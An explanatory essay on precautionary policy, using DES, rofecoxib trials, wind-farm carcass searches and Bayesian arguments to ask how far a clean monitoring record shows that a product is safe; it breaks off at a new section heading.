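# How much weight precautionary policy should give harms that current monitoring cannot observe

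## The decision and the ideas it needs

Precautionary policy restricts a product, substance or technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. It is hardest to apply when the monitoring system, meaning any arrangement for revealing harm in use (such as doctors' reports, field surveys or incident registers), has found none. The product may be safe, or there may be damage that nobody could observe, and an official usually cannot tell which from the record alone.

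Doctors misjudged diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, in this way for more than twenty years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for human use in 1941 and added the prevention of miscarriage in 1947, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), and advertisers recommended it for all pregnancies. The 2025 review *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* estimates that about 5 per cent of pregnant women in the United States took it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. DES did not prevent miscarriage, as William Dieckmann of the University of Chicago reported in 1953 after a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Doctors prescribed it less after that but did not stop, and ten years later the National Academy of Sciences still rated it "possibly effective".

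In 1966 doctors in Boston began seeing young women with clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix, a cancer previously seen only in older women. Arthur Herbst and Robert Scully of Massachusetts General Hospital collected eight cases, in patients aged 15 to 22, and interviewed the mothers. One mother wondered whether a drug she had taken while pregnant was involved. Seven of the eight had taken DES in the first three months of pregnancy, compared with at most one of 32 mothers in a comparison group, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Herbst published the result in April 1971 with Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer. Theirs was the first paper to connect the drug with the cancer, according to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. The FDA warned doctors against prescribing DES during pregnancy the same year, but European doctors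 continued to prescribe it until 1978.

The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* puts the number of exposed Americans, mothers and children together, at 5 to 10 million. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, some 40 times the usual risk. Other injuries were far more common. By the age of 45, 33 per cent of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, against 15 per cent of unexposed women, and 53 per cent had had a premature delivery, against 18 per cent. On those figures, there were about 180 extra cases of infertility for every daughter with the cancer. Yet the cancer led to the discovery that DES was harmful, because almost no young woman otherwise had that tumour and eight cases were enough to reveal the link. Infertility is common, so the cases DES caused did not stand out.

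The DES case shows unusually clearly how a clean record can mislead, but it can't show how often that happens. DES is famous because it went wrong, and nobody writes the history of the many clean records that are correct.

### Restrict, wait or investigate

In 1953, an official who knew Dieckmann's result and had no reports of cancer in children would have had three options. The first was to restrict the drug, by withdrawing it from pregnant women or limiting who could have it. The second was to wait, leaving it on sale and relying on doctors to report trouble. The third was to investigate, by tracing the children and examining them as they grew up.

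Waiting is also a decision, because more women take the drug every month it lasts. Investigation does not protect anyone by itself either. A study of the daughters that began in 1953 would probably have had to run for a decade or more before the cancers appeared, and the drug's makers would have kept selling it throughout unless the official also restricted it. Restriction deprives patients of whatever good the drug does. After Dieckmann's trial, DES had no known benefit in preventing miscarriage, so an official could have withdrawn it for that use on a very faint suspicion of harm without taking anything of proven value from patients. If the drug had worked, the same lack of observed harm would have left the official with a much harder choice.

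### Why a monitoring system may report nothing

Regulators commonly mistake "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". David Gee warns against this in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, referring to cases where no one has done the relevant research. Missing research is one of at least five reasons a record may show no harm, and DES and its aftermath provide examples of most of them.

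Monitoring may find no harm because there is none. Researchers have compared women exposed to DES before birth with unexposed women and found no difference in the rates of lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and other autoimmune diseases. When researchers have a reason to suspect harm and know whom to compare, as they did here, a finding of no difference deserves some trust.

A harm can also go unobserved because nobody has looked for it, and funding is a large part of the reason. Gee reports that over two decades the European Union spent about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards, and nearly all the rest on developing products. Control over the research matters too. The leaded petrol industry held a virtual monopoly on studies of leaded petrol from 1925 until the 1970s, so the authorities depended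 on whatever the industry chose to examine.

A third possibility is that the method used to look for the harm was too weak to detect it. The study may be too small, or the harm may add only slightly to a disease that has many other causes. For example, researchers have seen signs of a higher risk of preterm delivery among the granddaughters of women who took DES, but the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily account for it. One would expect such a result if there were no effect, but also if the effect were real and the study included too few granddaughters. The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill complained in 1965 that "far too often we deduce 'no difference' from 'no significance'", and Gee adds that the usual methods of epidemiology and toxicology are biased towards missing real harms.

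Monitoring sometimes misses a harm because the harm has not had time to appear. This is why it missed the cancers caused by DES. The patients in the first paper were at least 15, and the larger series that followed included nobody under 7. Through most of the 1950s, the record would have looked the same whether or not the drug caused cancer. The wait can continue after the first discovery. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) still compared women born between 1947 and 1971 with women born earlier, to track the risk as the younger group aged. Researchers did not report a doubled risk of pancreatic cancer in DES daughters until 2021, fifty years after the FDA's warning.

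Finally, the harm may be one that no known method can measure. Studies in mice suggest that DES alters methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA, and that animals can pass the change to their offspring. No laboratory in 1947 could have mapped this pattern, whatever its budget. Exposure can also be impossible to determine. Many people born in those years will never learn whether their mothers took DES because the medical records are gone, and better cancer screening will not show who was exposed.

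The remedy depends on which of these explanations is true. If nobody has looked for the harm, someone can. If the study was weak, a larger or better one is needed. If the harm is delayed, researchers have to wait for it or find an early sign that can stand in for the disease. If no method can detect the harm, more monitoring of the same kind wastes money, and any judgement has to rest on other grounds, such as how the substance acts in the body or what similar substances have done. Several explanations can also hold at once for a single product. In 1955, for example, the cancers had not had time to appear, and nobody could detect the effects on DNA.

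### Probabilities and errors

Much of this depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the monitoring system would have revealed a harm, or a single case of it, had it occurred. Suppose someone thinks it 30 per cent likely that a friend is at home, rings the doorbell and gets no answer. That initial estimate, the prior probability, should fall a long way if the bell is loud but stay the same if it is broken. The revised estimate is the posterior probability, and how far it is from the prior depends on how good the bell is. Ringing a broken bell ten times is no better than ringing it once. Repeated monitoring can have the same problem if a shared blind spot makes every round miss the same harm.

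In the early 1950s, the probability of detecting DES-related cancer was close to zero, so several years without reported cases gave a careful doctor almost no reason to lower whatever prior they held in 1947. By the late 1960s the probability was higher, but detection was still precarious. Someone had to recognise that the tumour was strange in a girl of that age and then connect it with a pill her mother had taken about two decades earlier, a connection prompted by a mother's passing remark.

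The doorbell example assumes a numerical prior, which is often unavailable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three conditions. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not have the full list of outcomes. Gee's example of ignorance is the hole in the ozone layer before 1974, when nobody was asking whether CFCs, gases used in refrigeration and aerosols, might cause one. DES in 1947 was arguably also a case of ignorance, since the doctors who later found the cancers had never heard of that tumour in young people.

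Whoever decides on such evidence can make two kinds of mistake. A regulatory false negative is a failure to act in time against a real harm, whether or not anyone was to blame. DES is an example. A regulatory false positive is action against a suspected harm that later proves not to exist. Reducing one kind of mistake generally increases the other, just as antivirus software set to miss fewer malicious programs will generally block more harmless ones. Ordinary scientific practice guards mainly against false positives, since a false claim that enters the body of knowledge can mislead researchers for years. This is sensible for a journal, but a regulator who adopts the same policy without thinking will tolerate more missed harms than the public might want. Guarding mainly against false negatives can also hurt people, if the regulator removes a product that was preventing disease.

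### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about this situation that differ in how much they require. The most widely accepted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This is the weak form of the principle, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. A government can still decline to act because the measure would cost too much, or because the threatened damage is minor and reversible.

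Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, gives their full statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They wrote that people should take precautions against any activity that threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Their version drops the earlier requirement that the harm be serious or irreversible, as well as the condition about cost. They also wrote that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

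Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, treats that last sentence as the bigger step, and places the two texts on a continuum. He borrows four points along it from the legal scholar Richard Stewart:

- Missing certainty does not rule out regulation.
- Regulators should keep exposure some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- Those who run a doubtful activity must use the best available technology unless they can show that the risk is negligible.
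- Regulators should prohibit a doubtful activity unless its supporters can show the same.

Sunstein regards the weak versions of the precautionary principle as a truism, but a useful one for answering people who demand proof before spending any money. He objects to the strong form because he thinks it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Sachs (2011) defends the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*.

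Precautionary rules are hard to apply to a product with a clean record because they require a threat. Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, divides such rules into four elements: a trigger (the severity of the feared harm and the quality of the information about it), the timing of action relative to proof, the response, and iteration, or returning to the question as knowledge improves. He argues that negotiators have weakened these elements over the years, reducing the principle "from a tiger to a housecat". But even the stronger version needs a trigger. The Rio and Wingspread texts both begin from a threat that somebody can already name, and Gee agrees that any responsible use of the principle requires some plausible evidence linking exposure to harm. An official in 1953 who had only monitoring data could have found nothing to apply in either text. The reasons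 to suspect a threat have to come from elsewhere: toxicity in animals, a substance's tendency to persist and accumulate, its resemblance to something already known to be dangerous, or its novelty. Gee lists all four as grounds for acting early.

### The two parts of weight

Deciding how much weight policy should give an unobserved harm involves two questions. The first is what probability to give the harm, and the second is how far that probability should move policy. Bradford Hill had the second in mind when he wrote that he would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, but would want very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up cigarettes. He set different standards because being wrong would do more harm in the latter cases.

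Some philosophers propose that a regulator should need less evidence to believe that something is dangerous than to believe that it is safe. Critics reply that this distorts people's beliefs about the world and ultimately does more harm than good. A practical problem is that an official might inflate the probability of harm and then also require a lower probability than usual before acting. This counts the same caution twice, and readers of the decision can't tell by how much. Toxicologists have a more open method. They take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for humans. This margin is a rule for action and doesn't require anyone to believe that people are a hundred times more sensitive than rats. Because it is explicit, anyone who thinks it is too large can challenge it.

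A decision-maker who keeps the two parts separate has eight steps to complete. Steps 1 to 4 concern the probability, and steps 5 to 8 concern what to do about it.

1. Work out how far the silence should lower the probability of harm.
2. Test what the monitoring system could really have detected.
3. Where a few cases have come in, estimate how many never did.
4. Use the history of comparable products to judge how likely a hidden harm was to begin with.
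5. Decide how much a harm of that size and probability should count against the product's benefits.
6. Make some allowance for harms with no known limit, and for harms that nobody has thought of.
7. Settle who must supply the missing evidence, and how much of it is enough.
8. Choose a measure, preferably one that officials can undo and that produces evidence while it is in force.

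## Working out what a clean record shows

Suppose a company has sold a new food additive for a year. Before it went on sale, toxicologists estimated from the history of similar additives that it had a 10 per cent chance of causing some serious illness. The monitoring system has reported no harm since. Anyone who knows how good the monitoring is can calculate exactly how far the estimate should now fall below 10 per cent.

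If 100 of 1,000 additives like this one are harmful, monitoring with a detection probability of 0.9 and no false alarms will expose 90 of the harmful ones and miss 10. The 900 harmless additives will also have clean records. That makes 910 additives with clean records, 10 of them harmful, so the probability that an additive with a clean record is harmful is 1.1 per cent. With a detection probability of 0.5, monitoring misses 50 harmful additives and the figure is 5.3 per cent. At 0.06, it misses 94 and the figure is 9.5 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent probability of harm before the year of monitoring.

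In general, if h is the prior probability of harm and d is the detection probability:

posterior = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the additive is harmful and the monitoring missed it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the additive is harmless. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to a year in which the monitoring detected no harm.

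The same calculation is shorter in odds. The additive starts at odds of 1 to 9 in favour of harm, and a clean record multiplies those odds by 1 − d. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean record if the additive is harmful divided by the probability if it is harmless. The second probability is 1 because there are no false alarms. Officials with very different priors can still agree on the ratio, so it helps to publish it separately. Because the ratio is never above 1, a clean record cannot make harm more likely, and it rules harm out only if detection is certain.

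All three detection probabilities could describe the same reporting system. Suppose doctors report 6 per cent of the cases they see, and a single report is enough to reveal the harm. An additive that causes one case then has a 6 per cent chance of discovery. With n cases, the chance that none is reported is 0.94ⁿ, so the chance of discovery is about 50 per cent with 11 cases and 90 per cent with 37. Even a poor system can therefore catch a common harm, which makes a clean record much better evidence against a common harm than against a rare one.

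Inferring safety from a clean record only works if each case of harm has its own separate chance of being detected. The thousandth case of infertility caused by DES was no more likely than the first to reveal that the drug was responsible.

### Ten silent years with one blind spot

Now suppose the additive has been on sale for ten years without a report, and the official does not know whether the monitoring can detect this kind of harm. There is an even chance that it can, with a detection probability of 0.9 each year. Otherwise it cannot detect the harm at all, perhaps because the illness resembles a common one.

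Treating the ten years as ten separate tests, each with a detection probability of 0.45 (the average of 0.9 and zero), understates the probability that the additive is harmful. On that assumption, a harmful additive would pass all ten with a probability of 0.55 to the tenth power, or about 0.25 per cent. The formula then gives a posterior of about 0.03 per cent, and most regulators would close the file.

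That answer is wrong, because monitoring that cannot detect the harm in one year cannot detect it in any of the ten. A harmful additive is certain to pass all ten years if the monitoring cannot detect the harm, and will almost never pass if the monitoring is good, so its overall chance of passing is one half. The posterior probability of harm is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 divided by (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or 5.3 per cent, which is nearly 190 times the earlier answer.

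The probability of harm falls from 10 per cent to 5.8 after the first year without a detection and 5.3 after the second, then stays there however many more such years follow. This floor depends on how likely the shared blind spot is. If the official thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the monitoring cannot detect the harm, the floor is 1.1 per cent, so ten years of this monitoring lower the probability about as much as one year of monitoring that definitely detects 90 per cent of harms. To get the probability down to 0.1 per cent, the official would need to be about 99 per cent sure that the monitoring works.

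A clean record reveals very little about whether the monitoring can detect harm. After ten clean years, the probability that it cannot has risen from 50 per cent to 53. Most additives are harmless, so the official would expect a clean record from either kind of monitoring.

### What people do not mention

Reports about other matters can give some idea of whether a monitoring system works. This matters most for spontaneous reporting, in which drug regulators rely on doctors, patients and companies to send in suspected cases. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot and Shachter, 2013) examines a similar problem in diagnostic software for doctors. If a doctor asks what is wrong and the patient mentions only a rash, the doctor also learns that the patient probably does not have crushing chest pain. A "yes" to "Do you have a rash?" would have told the doctor only about the rash. The software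 of the time ignored what patients did not mention, and asked about illnesses that they would almost certainly have brought up.

Their correction needs two numbers for each symptom. The first, P, is the chance that a patient who has the symptom will report it. The second, B, is how many times likelier a patient is to speak of the symptom when it is present than when it is absent. People do sometimes volunteer that they have no fever, and they do so with probability P/B. The likelihood ratio for silence is then:

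B(1 − P) / (B − P)

In their example, a patient with a rash has a 95 per cent chance of reporting it, and B is 5. A patient with a rash says nothing about it 5 per cent of the time, and a patient without one says nothing 81 per cent of the time. The ratio of the first figure to the second is about 0.06, so silence cuts the odds of a rash to roughly a sixteenth. If nobody reported absent symptoms, B would be infinite and the ratio would fall to 1 − P, the same formula as for the additive. If people mentioned present and absent symptoms equally often, the ratio would be 1 and silence would not change the odds.

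Peot and Shachter tried this on a program that diagnoses nerve disorders of the hand and arm. They entered three symptoms of cubital tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the elbow. Without the correction, the program rated carpal tunnel syndrome nearly as likely, simply because more than three-quarters of the clinic's patients had it. As they raised B, the probabilities of the competing disorders fell more than tenfold. This single case illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it improves a diagnosis.

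The program also addresses blind spots by estimating from the conversation how readily a patient reports symptoms, since some patients mention everything and others almost nothing. A patient who mentions nothing is probably reticent, so the program gives less weight to each unmentioned symptom. In a version where patients are readier to mention severe symptoms than mild ones, if a patient reports a rash but doesn't mention chest pain, the probability of a heart attack falls from 1 per cent to 0.18 per cent. If a patient reports chest pain but doesn't mention a rash, the probability of a rash falls only from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, because the patient might easily have left it out.

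A register with hundreds of complaints of stomach upset and none of liver failure is better evidence that a product does not cause liver failure than an empty register is, because the complaints show that people know about the register and use it. But they show this only for illnesses that people would connect with the product. Someone who reports a stomach ache an hour after a meal might not report a cancer twenty years later.

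### Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Statisticians have a slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, it contradicts the argument above. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it using the example of an expedition that digs for fossils of an animal intermediate between two living species. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) presents both his argument and a rival reading of the slogan.

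Finding the fossil would be evidence that the two species share an ancestor, because the find is more probable if they do. Not finding it is therefore less probable if they do, since the probabilities of finding and not finding it add up to one on either hypothesis. So a failed search counts at least slightly against common ancestry. Sober concludes that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as it stands, and that people who use it should mean that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence. Few animals become fossils and few fossils lie where someone digs, so a failed search multiplies the odds of common ancestry by a number close to 1. If the expedition never dug because its truck broke down, the lack of a fossil is not evidence either way, and the same is true when nobody has looked for a harm.

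Strevens thinks the slogan can mean something stronger. He calls evidence objective to the extent that people agree on its likelihood ratio. If the intermediate animal never existed, everyone agrees that the expedition will find no fossil of it. If the animal did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on where it lived, what ate it, how its remains might have entered the rock and whether the expedition chose the right rock. Scientists will disagree about all of these. They agree that the failure counts against the animal's existence, but not on how much. Strevens argues that agreement on the direction alone is worthless, because it leaves them unable to choose between "it probably never existed" and "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

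A successful search does not have this problem. A fossil can only come from an animal that lived, so finding one proves the animal existed, whatever anyone thought the chances were.

Disputes over products show the same asymmetry. Suppose the additive's manufacturer thinks monitoring would detect harm with probability 0.9, and a critic thinks the probability is 0.06. From the same prior, clean record and formula, the manufacturer calculates a 1.1 per cent chance that the additive is harmful, and the critic calculates 9.5 per cent. One confirmed case would make them agree at once, but another year without one would not unless they first agreed on what the monitoring can detect.

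Strevens does not fully endorse the position he describes. He admits that on this view, no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence unless the search covered every possible place, and he finds this rather extreme. Under his own definition, objectivity comes in degrees, so regulators can increase it by measuring the detection probability, for instance by planting known cases and counting how many the monitoring finds. The dispute then narrows greatly to whether the planted cases resemble the real ones.

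Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* offers a more practical defence of arguing from silence. Brewer points out that scientists who study the distant past treat missing traces as evidence even when they did not strongly expect to find any. He thinks they are right to, because the argument gives them a framework for investigating the background assumptions, such as whether a trace would have survived. He is criticising the view that absence counts only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Sober's version already allows for weak evidence, so it largely escapes the criticism. A regulator can still use Brewer's advice by treating a puzzling silence as a reason to find out why nobody has reported anything.

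### Harms that remove their own witnesses

A harm can also lower the chance that anyone will be left to report it. A survey of people who have taken a drug for ten years will not include those it killed in the second year. How much this matters depends on when the researchers chose their sample. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) shows this with an example about diet. A man seeks out ten living centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because he would have found ten living centenarians even if the diet were bad for people. If he had picked ten young people at random who ate the diet, and all of them had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for it.

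The extreme case is a catastrophe that leaves no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate such dangers when they rely on the past. Geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, however common such asteroids are, because nobody would be around to look for it. The paper calls this unobservable part of history the "anthropic shadow".

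They illustrate the size of the error with a volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and people survive the eruption in 5 of the other 50. Only 5 of the 55 worlds with survivors, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the eruption becomes deadlier. For events certain to cause extinction, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

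If they are right, clean records provide no evidence about the harms that precautionary policy is most meant to prevent. In the formula, the detection probability for a fatal harm would be zero, because no living person could find one on record.

Thomas thinks the argument solves the problem backwards. It starts from a known chance of eruption and calculates what survivors will probably find, but someone reading the geological record has to estimate the chance from what survivors found. He compares this to flipping a coin many times to learn whether it is fair, near a dog that sometimes barks at heads but stays silent throughout. Once the person flipping the coin has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds nothing, though it would otherwise suggest there were few. Likewise, once people have counted past eruptions, the fact that none was fatal adds nothing to their estimate of how often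 eruptions happen.

Two effects cancel out on this account. Among survivors, the record tends to understate the rate, as Ćirković and colleagues say, but they leave out that surviving for a very long time is also a sign that the rate is low. For a harm that is always fatal, survival is the only evidence, and it can be good evidence, just as a thousand tails in a row is good evidence that a coin rarely lands heads.

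Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance and would have lived to see a fatal eruption there. She can clearly learn from the absence of such eruptions. A person on Earth knows the same facts about Earth's history, and Thomas sees no reason why he should draw a different conclusion merely because he would not have survived a fatal eruption.

Another critique, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, objects that the argument in *Anthropic Shadow* needs a very particular choice of reference class, the group of observers from which a person treats themselves as randomly drawn. Bostrom, one of the three who proposed the shadow, had argued in an earlier book that people should trust such reasoning only if it holds up under different choices of reference class.

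Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. As he acknowledges, his reply still depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. It also gives little reassurance about new technologies, because it needs a long record. A technology with a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying everyone would have an 82 per cent chance of not doing so in its first twenty years. Surviving those years would therefore lower the odds that the technology is this dangerous by less than a fifth, with or without an anthropic shadow.

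### How large an unseen harm could be

A drug may well injure somebody, so a regulator often wants to know how many people it could be injuring without anyone having noticed.

Suppose n people have taken a drug, none has had a certain reaction, and anyone who had it would have been counted. If the true risk is p per person, the chance of no cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound on the risk at the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. This happens when np is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. No cases among 30,000 users gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000, because a higher risk would have produced at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time.

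The rule is simple but easy to misuse, mainly because it assumes that every case is reported. If doctors report only 6 per cent of cases, roughly what researchers have found for the side effects of drugs, then the bound of 1 in 10,000 applies only to reported cases. Dividing it by 0.06 gives a bound of 1 in 600 for all cases. A clean record among the 30,000 users is then consistent with as many as 50 injuries, rather than 3.

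The number n must also count only people who have been followed long enough for the harm to appear. For the DES cancers, n was still effectively zero in 1955, no matter how many pregnant women had taken the drug, so the rule would have given no useful bound.

Even with perfect reporting, a short clean record can be nearly uninformative. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a well-known example involving a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new one on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The old agent would also have had a clean record in 167 patients about 78 per cent of the time, so the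 trial could hardly have distinguished the two.

### Wind farms that find no dead bats

Wind turbines kill birds and bats, and for a rare species even a few deaths can matter. People who search under the turbines often find no bodies. There may have been no deaths, or scavengers may have taken the bodies, the bodies may have fallen outside the search area, or the searchers may have missed them. Scientists at the US Geological Survey and Oregon State University have developed a method for such cases, with software called Evidence of Absence.

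*Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* (Huso, Dalthorp and Dail, 2015) shows how to calculate how many animals may have died when searchers find none. Field experiments first establish the chance, d, that searchers will find any one dead animal. If M animals died, the probability that searchers find none of them is (1 − d) to the power M. Given a prior, Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each possible number of deaths. With a flat prior, which treats every number as equally likely before the search, the probability that more than m animals died is (1 − d) to the power m + 1. The 95 per cent upper bound is the smallest m for which this probability is 5 per cent or less.

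At a detection probability of 0.5, for example, 0.5 to the fifth power is about 3 per cent, so the bound is 4 deaths. The table shows the results for three levels of detection. The last column uses a different prior instead of the flat one. This prior has a mean of two deaths, and each number of deaths is two-thirds as likely as the one below it.

| Chance of finding each carcass | 95% bound, flat prior | 95% bound, prior averaging two deaths |
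|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The same empty search can therefore mean at most one death or as many as 28. The choice of prior makes a large difference when detection is poor and none when it is excellent. Huso and colleagues found the same pattern in their own calculations, where the prior clearly affected the bound when detection was below about 0.15 and hardly mattered above about 0.45. If searches improve enough, people no longer need to agree on a prior.

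In the United States, an incidental take permit allows a project to kill up to a fixed number of protected animals by accident, and the operator has to provide evidence that it has stayed within that number. USGS warns that finding no carcasses may not provide that evidence. Assessors can instead compare the permitted number with the upper bound on deaths. If a permit allows ten deaths and assessors use a flat prior and a 95 per cent bound, a wind farm whose searchers find one carcass in ten would fail even if they found none all year. It would need a detection probability of about 0.24 to pass. Operators therefore gain nothing by searching badly, as they would if only confirmed deaths counted.

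Permits can last for years, and nobody searches thoroughly every year. USGS's *Some Approaches to Accounting for Incidental Carcass Discoveries in Non-Monitored Years* considers a site with formal surveys in the first year, at a detection probability of 0.15, followed by four years in which only maintenance crews might come across a carcass. It compares leaving out what the crews find, counting it, and using it to adjust the prior. The calculations assume that the crews have a probability of between 0.005 and 0.05 of finding any one carcass. With the lower probability and a flat prior, a year in which the crews found nothing would leave a 95 per cent upper bound of nearly 600 deaths.

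*Evidence of absence (v2.0) software user guide* (Dalthorp, Huso and Dail, 2017) describes how regulators can use the later version of the software to explore such choices before they set the terms of a long permit. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service offers training in the software. The method suits wind farms unusually well because a dead bat under a turbine has an obvious cause, and researchers can put out carcasses to see how many the searchers find. They cannot run an equivalent test for a cancer that appears twenty years after exposure.

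### Cautious bounds and candid priors

Winkler and colleagues argue against using the upper bound as the single number in a decision, which an official may be inclined to do out of caution. They draw partly on the experience of one of them, Smith, whose newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives, and there had been none among the earlier results.

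The rule of three puts the false positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. At that rate, and with a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000, the chance that Casey was ill is just under 2 per cent. If the false positive rate is zero, as it was in the raw record, she was certainly ill. The paper's estimate, based on what its authors and medical experts knew about the test, was a false positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3 per cent chance of illness. Rounding an input up for safety can raise or lower the final answer, and here the "cautious" bound on the test's error rate made the danger to the child look about three times smaller than the best estimate did.

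They recommend instead that analysts use a prior that reflects their own beliefs and report the full range of possibilities that results. Priors designed to be neutral do not avoid the problem when there are no cases. A flat prior on the contrast agent's risk assigns a 50 per cent chance to the agent harming more than half of all patients, which no radiologist believes. Other supposedly neutral priors give very different answers, so the 95 per cent bound after 167 clean patients can be anything from almost zero to 1.8 per cent, depending on the prior. After 10 clean patients, it can be as high as 23.8 per cent.

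For the contrast agent, they suggest a prior centred on the old agent's risk of 0.15 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 per cent. After 167 clean patients, the estimated risk to the next patient is 0.022 per cent, and the 95 per cent bound is 0.11 per cent. A hospital using the rule of three would compare an upper bound of 1.8 per cent with the old agent's 0.15 per cent and keep the old agent. By the candid estimate, the new agent is about seven times safer, so keeping the old one would injure more patients.

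A sevenfold improvement is large for a trial that the old agent would usually have passed. It comes from the shape of the prior. Most of the original 0.15 per cent average came from a small chance that the new agent was much more dangerous than the old one, and 167 clean patients are enough to make that unlikely. A different prior with the same average could have moved much less, as the paper's comparisons show. Across many strengths of prior around that average, the bound varied widely but never went above 0.4 per cent.

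Their approach works best when the new product has a close, well-studied relative. The old contrast agent supplies the average for the new one, and few people would object to using it. When a product is unlike anything before it, the prior itself is in dispute, and an honest analyst may have to publish results under several priors. The additive's prior of 10 per cent came from the record of similar additives. A critic who thought 30 per cent more reasonable would get 4.1 per cent after a year in which monitoring detected no harm if the detection probability were 0.9, and 28.7 per cent if it were 0.06.

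## Testing what the monitoring could have detected

In the food additive example, poor detection raised the final probability of harm more than tripling the prior did. People who disagree about what a clean record shows may therefore make more progress by examining the monitoring than by arguing about the prior, and the monitoring is usually easier to test.

An auditor can check a monitoring system for several faults. The system may record the wrong outcome, or follow too few people for too short a time. The harm may be mistaken for an ordinary illness. Searchers may overlook visible cases, software may set aside relevant readings, and the party under scrutiny may be hiding information.

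### Outcome, numbers and time

An audit has to start with a particular harm, because a system that can detect one harm may miss another. The auditor needs to know whether the system records that harm, how many people it covers and how long it follows them.

The answers can vary even within one study. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, describes APPROVe, a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. The trial tested whether taking the drug for three years would stop polyps from growing back in the bowel. Patients were randomly assigned, 1,287 to rofecoxib and 1,299 to a placebo. An outside committee, which did not know who had taken which, reviewed every serious event that might have involved a blood clot, including heart attacks and strokes. It confirmed such events in 46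 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the rate, from 0.78 per 100 patient-years on the placebo to 1.50 on the drug (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year).

Counting only deaths would have missed rofecoxib's cardiovascular harms, because death rates in the two groups were similar. Heart failure was more common on rofecoxib from about the fifth month. Clots were about equally common in both groups for the first 18 months, after which the rates diverged. A one-year trial could therefore have detected the increase in heart failure but found no increase in heart attacks.

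APPROVe may have shown no early harm because the clots take 18 months to appear, or because it had too few patients to detect them sooner. The American Academy of Family Physicians' digest *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a pooled analysis of the manufacturer's trials, with 52 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 12 in the control groups. The researchers found that the length of the trial made no significant difference to the risk, and they disputed the claim that the danger began only after 18 months. If they are right, a larger trial would have found the harm sooner, but if the delay was real, only a longer trial would have helped.

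Simple arithmetic often shows whether a study was large enough to detect a harm. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients rofecoxib and 1,000 a placebo for three months, and the drug doubles the rate of clots from the first day. At the rates in APPROVe, about four patients on the drug and two on the placebo would have a clot. A gap of two often arises by chance, so the trial would probably find no significant difference.

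### Harms that look like common illnesses

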